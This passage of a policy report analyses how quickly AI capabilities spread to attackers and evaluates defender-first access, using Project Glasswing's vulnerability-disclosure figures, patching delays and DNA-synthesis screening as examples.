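Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that computation per dollar doubled about every two years, and that the computation needed for a given result in image recognition halved every nine months. Together, these trends cut the cost of a given result by a factor of about 3.6 a year. At that rate, a capability that cost $100 million to create would cost $28 million a year later, $8 million after two years and about $600,000 after four. A group with $1 million to spend would have to wait a little over three and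 a half years to create it. Costs for language models may fall at a different rate.

Once a company publishes a model's weights, other people can immediately use the model without paying to train it. The measured lags are a matter of months because a criminal only has to wait for a company to release a model, rather than until he can afford to train one himself.

The performance effect can help defenders, because the companies with the best models can use them to find weaknesses before anyone finds them with a weaker model. Pilz and colleagues see two limits to this. Followers catch up if extra performance stops being useful for a task, and some fields favor the attacker. For example, even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. For such capabilities, Pilz and colleagues want governments to prepare ways of restricting access early.

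### Giving defenders the model first

Under defender-first access, a developer gives selected defenders a model before the public gets it. The head start is real only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Commey gives the chance of this as

chance of a head start = m/(m + a) × (1 − e^(−(m + a)w))

Here m is the yearly rate at which defenders deploy protection, a is the yearly rate at which a sophisticated adversary finds a substitute, and w is the length of the window in years. The fraction is the chance that defenders finish before the adversary. The part in parentheses is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the window closes.

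In one of Commey's cases, m is 0.5 per year, so defenders take two years on average. The adversary's rate is 4 per year, so it takes three months on average, and the window lasts one year. The fraction is 0.5/4.5, or about 0.111, and the part in parentheses is about 0.989. Multiplying the two gives a chance of a head start of about 11 percent. The table shows how this chance changes with other inputs.

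| Change to the example | Chance of a head start |
|---|---|
| None | 11.0% |
| The window lasts six months | 9.9% |
| The window never closes | 11.1% |
| The adversary takes four times as long (a = 1) | 25.9% |
| Defenders deploy four times as fast (m = 2) | 33.3% |
| Both of the last two changes | 63.3% |

Extending the early-access period achieves almost nothing here, because the adversary has usually found a substitute long before it ends. Commey therefore recommends tying early access to milestones, such as tested patches, as well as to a date.

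The formula describes one typical defender and assumes that the protection works and that no chosen defender leaks the model. It also counts protection that arrives a day late as worthless, which is too strict. A downloaded model stays in circulation indefinitely, so late protection against it can keep preventing harm for years.

### Project Glasswing

In 2026, Anthropic tried giving defenders access to a model before the public. Project Glasswing, launched on 7 April, gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding software flaws. In June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organizations would join, including some in power, water and health care. Anthropic expected many competitors to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

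Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that the partners had quickly found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that outsiders can't measure most of the partners' progress, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own software quietly.

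The public record covers open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic scanned this software and reported flaws to the maintainers, many of them volunteers. Coopersmith (2026) quoted the company's first public count in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) updated the count on 2 November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
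| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

In a little over five months, maintainers patched about 530 more flaws while Anthropic reported about 3,500 more. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the existing backlog. The backlog is probably smaller than it looks, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, and some will be false alarms or too minor to fix. But a patch protects only the people who install it.

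People can't check and fix software flaws as fast as AI finds them. Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. By October, it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and reviewed only about 6,000, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

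The new service leaves more of the checking to maintainers who sign up for it. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*, 2026). Anthropic's analysis rated 44 low and one medium. Of 34 reports published by early November, curl had rejected 19 and confirmed six as minor, with nine undecided, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

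VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, considers the project a disappointment. It counts only 217 fixes, just 15 of them since early September. Cornelißen explains that 217 is the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while maintainers have released patches for 629 flaws. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, which it takes as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. Anthropic may have done so, but successful patching would also keep the number of exploited flaws low.

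In June the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. Anthropic follows the software industry's custom of keeping a flaw secret for up to 90 days so that attackers can't use it before a patch exists. That is a good reason to keep a single flaw secret, but the secrecy also makes the project hard for outsiders to judge.

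The head start seems to have lasted about seven months, until the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched a later Mythos model in the British tests described earlier. By then Firefox users had benefited considerably, but maintainers had patched only an eighth of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported. Nobody knows how many they would have patched without the project. Stenberg thinks other people with capable models would probably have found and reported the curl flaws anyway.

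### Faster patching

Once a user installs a working patch, attackers can no longer exploit the flaw, whichever AI model they use. Organizations can also protect themselves before a patch exists. Anthropic recommends stricter default settings, detailed logs and multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity in addition to a password.

Patching can be very fast when a company controls its own code. Business customers used an Anthropic security tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after its release. Fixes take much longer to reach other people's devices. If a maintainer needs two weeks to write a fix, and the fix then takes 181 days to reach phones, as in the Android cases described earlier, the total is about six and a half months. Open-weight models trail hosted ones in hacking ability by about four to seven months, so many such fixes would arrive after open-weight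 models had caught up.

Better sorting of reports could save some of that time. On 14 July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that receives reports of flaws found with AI, checks and ranks them, and passes them to the government and operators of critical infrastructure. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures on how quickly anyone fixed the flaws.

Developers can also remove whole classes of flaw. Most of the published flaws on Anthropic's list are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. Memory-safe languages block most such errors automatically, and AI models can help rewrite existing programs in these languages. But a rewrite protects only people who install the new version. Routers whose makers no longer support them will get neither the rewritten program nor the patches.

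### Screening DNA orders

An AI model might explain how to make a dangerous virus, but making one still requires physical materials. Pilz and colleagues suggest controls on laboratory equipment and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop someone even if the knowledge were widely available.

Laboratories usually buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Companies that screen orders use software to compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a match, an expert examines the order and the company checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason for it.

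A company can introduce screening fairly quickly, and a software update applies to every later order. Many large suppliers have screened voluntarily for more than a decade, but reaching the others takes legislation or pressure from customers. Under President Biden, the US government planned to require federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules. Partial coverage gives weak protection because a determined buyer needs only one supplier that doesn't screen.

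Screening also has to improve as AI does. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software missed them. The updated software then caught most of the redesigned versions, but not all.

Some laboratories make DNA on their own machines, and a rule that new machines must screen sequences would not change those already sold. If laboratories replaced 10 percent of the remaining older machines each year, about 35 percent would still be in use after ten years. Where a machine needs the manufacturer's own cartridges, the manufacturer could check customers before selling them more, but it could not do this for machines that run on ordinary chemicals. Many older machines make only short strands of DNA, and joining these takes skill, so the machines are more useful to experts than to novices.

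Protective equipment avoids this problem. A good mask filters out a virus regardless of who designed the virus. A government can stockpile masks without replacing anything people already own, though it has to replace the masks as they expire.

### When restriction delays defenders

One objection to keeping an AI model from the public is that it holds back defenders more than it does capable attackers. In Commey's model, this happens when the attackers find substitutes faster than the defenders do.

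This objection has some force. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but only about 200 organizations were in Glasswing or about to join. But many of those 200 maintain software that others rely on, so one fix can protect millions of people. Organizations outside the project could also use public models, which already find many flaws. In October Anthropic widened access by merging Glasswing with its program for verified security professionals, according to Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

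Immediate release might not help the defenders who were left out. Commey also considers a case in which everyone gets the weights on the same day but needs time to put them to use. With his starting values, publishing a safeguarded model immediately beats a defender-first window only if defenders can use it sooner than sophisticated adversaries can. A water company with no security staff would probably be slower than those adversaries. It would gain more from a supplier that had early access and fixed the software for it.

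### Whether a few months are enough

Toner accepts that an adaptation buffer may be too short. A new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, or critical infrastructure could prove very hard to secure. US civilian agencies had a year just to remove unsupported network equipment, which is longer than any of the recent lags between hosted and open-weight models. Vaccines and new laws can take even longer.

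A lag of a few months is too short for an institution that starts planning when a hosted model first shows a dangerous capability. But Toner starts counting the buffer earlier, when people can clearly forecast the capability. In early 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in making known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun. A government that started stockpiling masks then would have had nearly two years by now.

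Although acting on forecasts means spending some money on threats that never arrive, it makes a short delay more useful. Suppose a water company needs two years to replace its control systems, and an open-weight model that could be used to attack the old ones will appear in 18 months. If the company starts today, a safeguard that delays the model by six months gives it just enough time to finish. If it starts only when the model appears, it will be exposed for two years with or without the safeguard.
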